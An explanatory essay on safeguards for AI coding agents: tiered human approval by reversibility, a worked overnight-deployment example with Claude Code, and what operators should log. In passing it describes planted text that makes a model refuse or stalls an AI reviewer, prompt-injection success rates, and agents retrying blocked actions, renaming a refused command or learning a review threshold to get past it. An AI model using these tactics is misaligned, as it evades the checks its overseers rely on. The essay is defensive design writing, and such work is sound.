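The main objection to strict limits is that anyone who can cause refusals can halt the agent, just as a stranger can lock the owner out of an account. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes how text that Claude read could make it keep refusing, a problem Anthropic had fixed by May 2026. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted content can also stall an AI reviewer. A time limit on the review then either lets actions through unchecked or denies service to legitimate users.

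Strict limits can also make an agent nearly useless. In one test, *LEANGUARD* let agents read but not write. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Few operators would keep such a strict limit in place. In a post about its automated code reviewer, OpenAI says that people bypass slow or noisy defences, so it accepted somewhat more missed problems.

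The best reply to both objections is to apply the strict rule only where a mistake would be permanent. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run while the operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) makes a similar split inside the harness, holding reversible changes in a buffer until they succeed and sending irreversible ones, such as emails, through a stricter process. An attacker who causes refusals can then delay the irreversible steps, but the rest of the work continues.

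For this to work, routine actions must not depend on the reviewer that the attacker can stall. AWS also warns against letting a language model that reads untrusted content decide how risky a request is. The final decision should follow fixed rules.

Reversibility is hard to establish. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. The harness must have a complete record of that state, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo a disclosure, and neither can *L3M*, a harness that saves a file's old contents before the agent overwrites it.

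Restoring a file to exactly how it was before an agent edited it also erases any edits a colleague has made since. In their tests, Waghmare and Sufi avoided this by merging the changes and leaving overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

Sorting actions by reversibility may not reduce interruptions either. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded harmless runs, they counted 1,904 approval requests, against 1,895 under a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. Their rules flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while the simpler rule flagged it in 18, but the difference came entirely from treating web browsing as a possible leak. Sorting by reversibility is therefore better supported as a way to put strict checks in the right places than as a way to reduce approval requests.

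### The overnight deployment

The engineer in the example can quickly restore the old version of the billing service, but that doesn't reverse payments. Customers who were charged twice need refunds, which compensate them but don't restore the earlier state. The deployment therefore belongs under the strict rule.

Before going to bed, the engineer could let the agent deploy to a test copy of the service that can't charge anyone. This is better than lifting Claude Code's soft deny by naming the live deployment in a message, because the new code doesn't exist at 10 p.m. and the engineer would be approving something nobody has read. For an engineer who wants live deployments to wait, a deny rule is also more reliable than an instruction in the conversation. Claude Code rereads such instructions from the conversation, so they can be lost when the harness shortens a long one.

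At 1 a.m. the reviewer refuses the live deployment and cites the production rule. The agent deploys to the test copy instead and runs the tests there. It saves the request for later, along with the exact version, the test results and instructions for restoring the old version, then starts on tasks that don't need the new service. If it proposes the same deployment again, the harness returns the stored refusal without asking the reviewer, so the agent can't get a different verdict by repeating the request.

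The engineer reads the request at 7 a.m. and approves that version of the code for one attempt. The harness confirms that the code hasn't changed, and the reviewer checks the action again. The service starts at least six hours late. If that delay were a serious problem, the team could put an informed colleague on call, but the colleague would also need to read the change.

A team that deploys every night might want a standing approval for this service. Given the money at stake, that approval should at least expire soon and apply only when tests pass.

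### What an operator should log

Operators should record each time an escape hatch opens, along with its trigger, the refused actions that led to it and the number of actions reviewed in the session. If the hatch opens mostly for one storage address, that address is probably missing from the trusted list. If agents often keep trying until just past the threshold and then stop, somebody should read the transcripts, because an agent that had learned the threshold would behave this way.

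Claude Code can support such a log by passing the exact input of each denied call to a user-written hook. Its built-in list of denials is not enough, because it omits actions blocked when the classifier returned no usable verdict. For human decisions, AWS recommends recording who decided, when the request arrived, when it was answered and whether it was escalated. It also advises monitoring the length of the approval queue. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues track added delay, user overrides and the commands that most often need review. These measures can give early warning that users are losing patience.

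The log should also show which actions were allowed after the hatch opened, and whether they had the same effect as the refused action. The hatch has worked if the agent switched to a safer substitute, but not if it ran the original command under another name. Inconsistent verdicts matter too, because an agent can retry a blocked action. Gomes and McPeak ran test cases repeatedly and treated one that was allowed six times and blocked four times as a sign of an unclear policy. If the verdicts were independent, an agent that proposed such an action three times would have a 94% chance of having it allowed at least once.

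Finally, the operator needs to follow up on outcomes. A possible model is Anthropic's severity scale, which runs from 0 for a fully reversible change in the local workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. Suppose people later had to reverse 20 of 1,000 actions approved before the threshold (2%) and 5 of 50 approved after it (10%). With only 50 actions in the second group, the true rate after the threshold could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

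A higher rate wouldn't by itself show that the hatch had loosened the check, because actions that reach the threshold are already more suspect. A fairer test is to give an expert an unlabeled sample of approved and refused actions from both sides of the threshold. The operator can then compare the share of dangerous actions approved before the threshold with the share approved after it, using similar actions that the expert judged dangerous.
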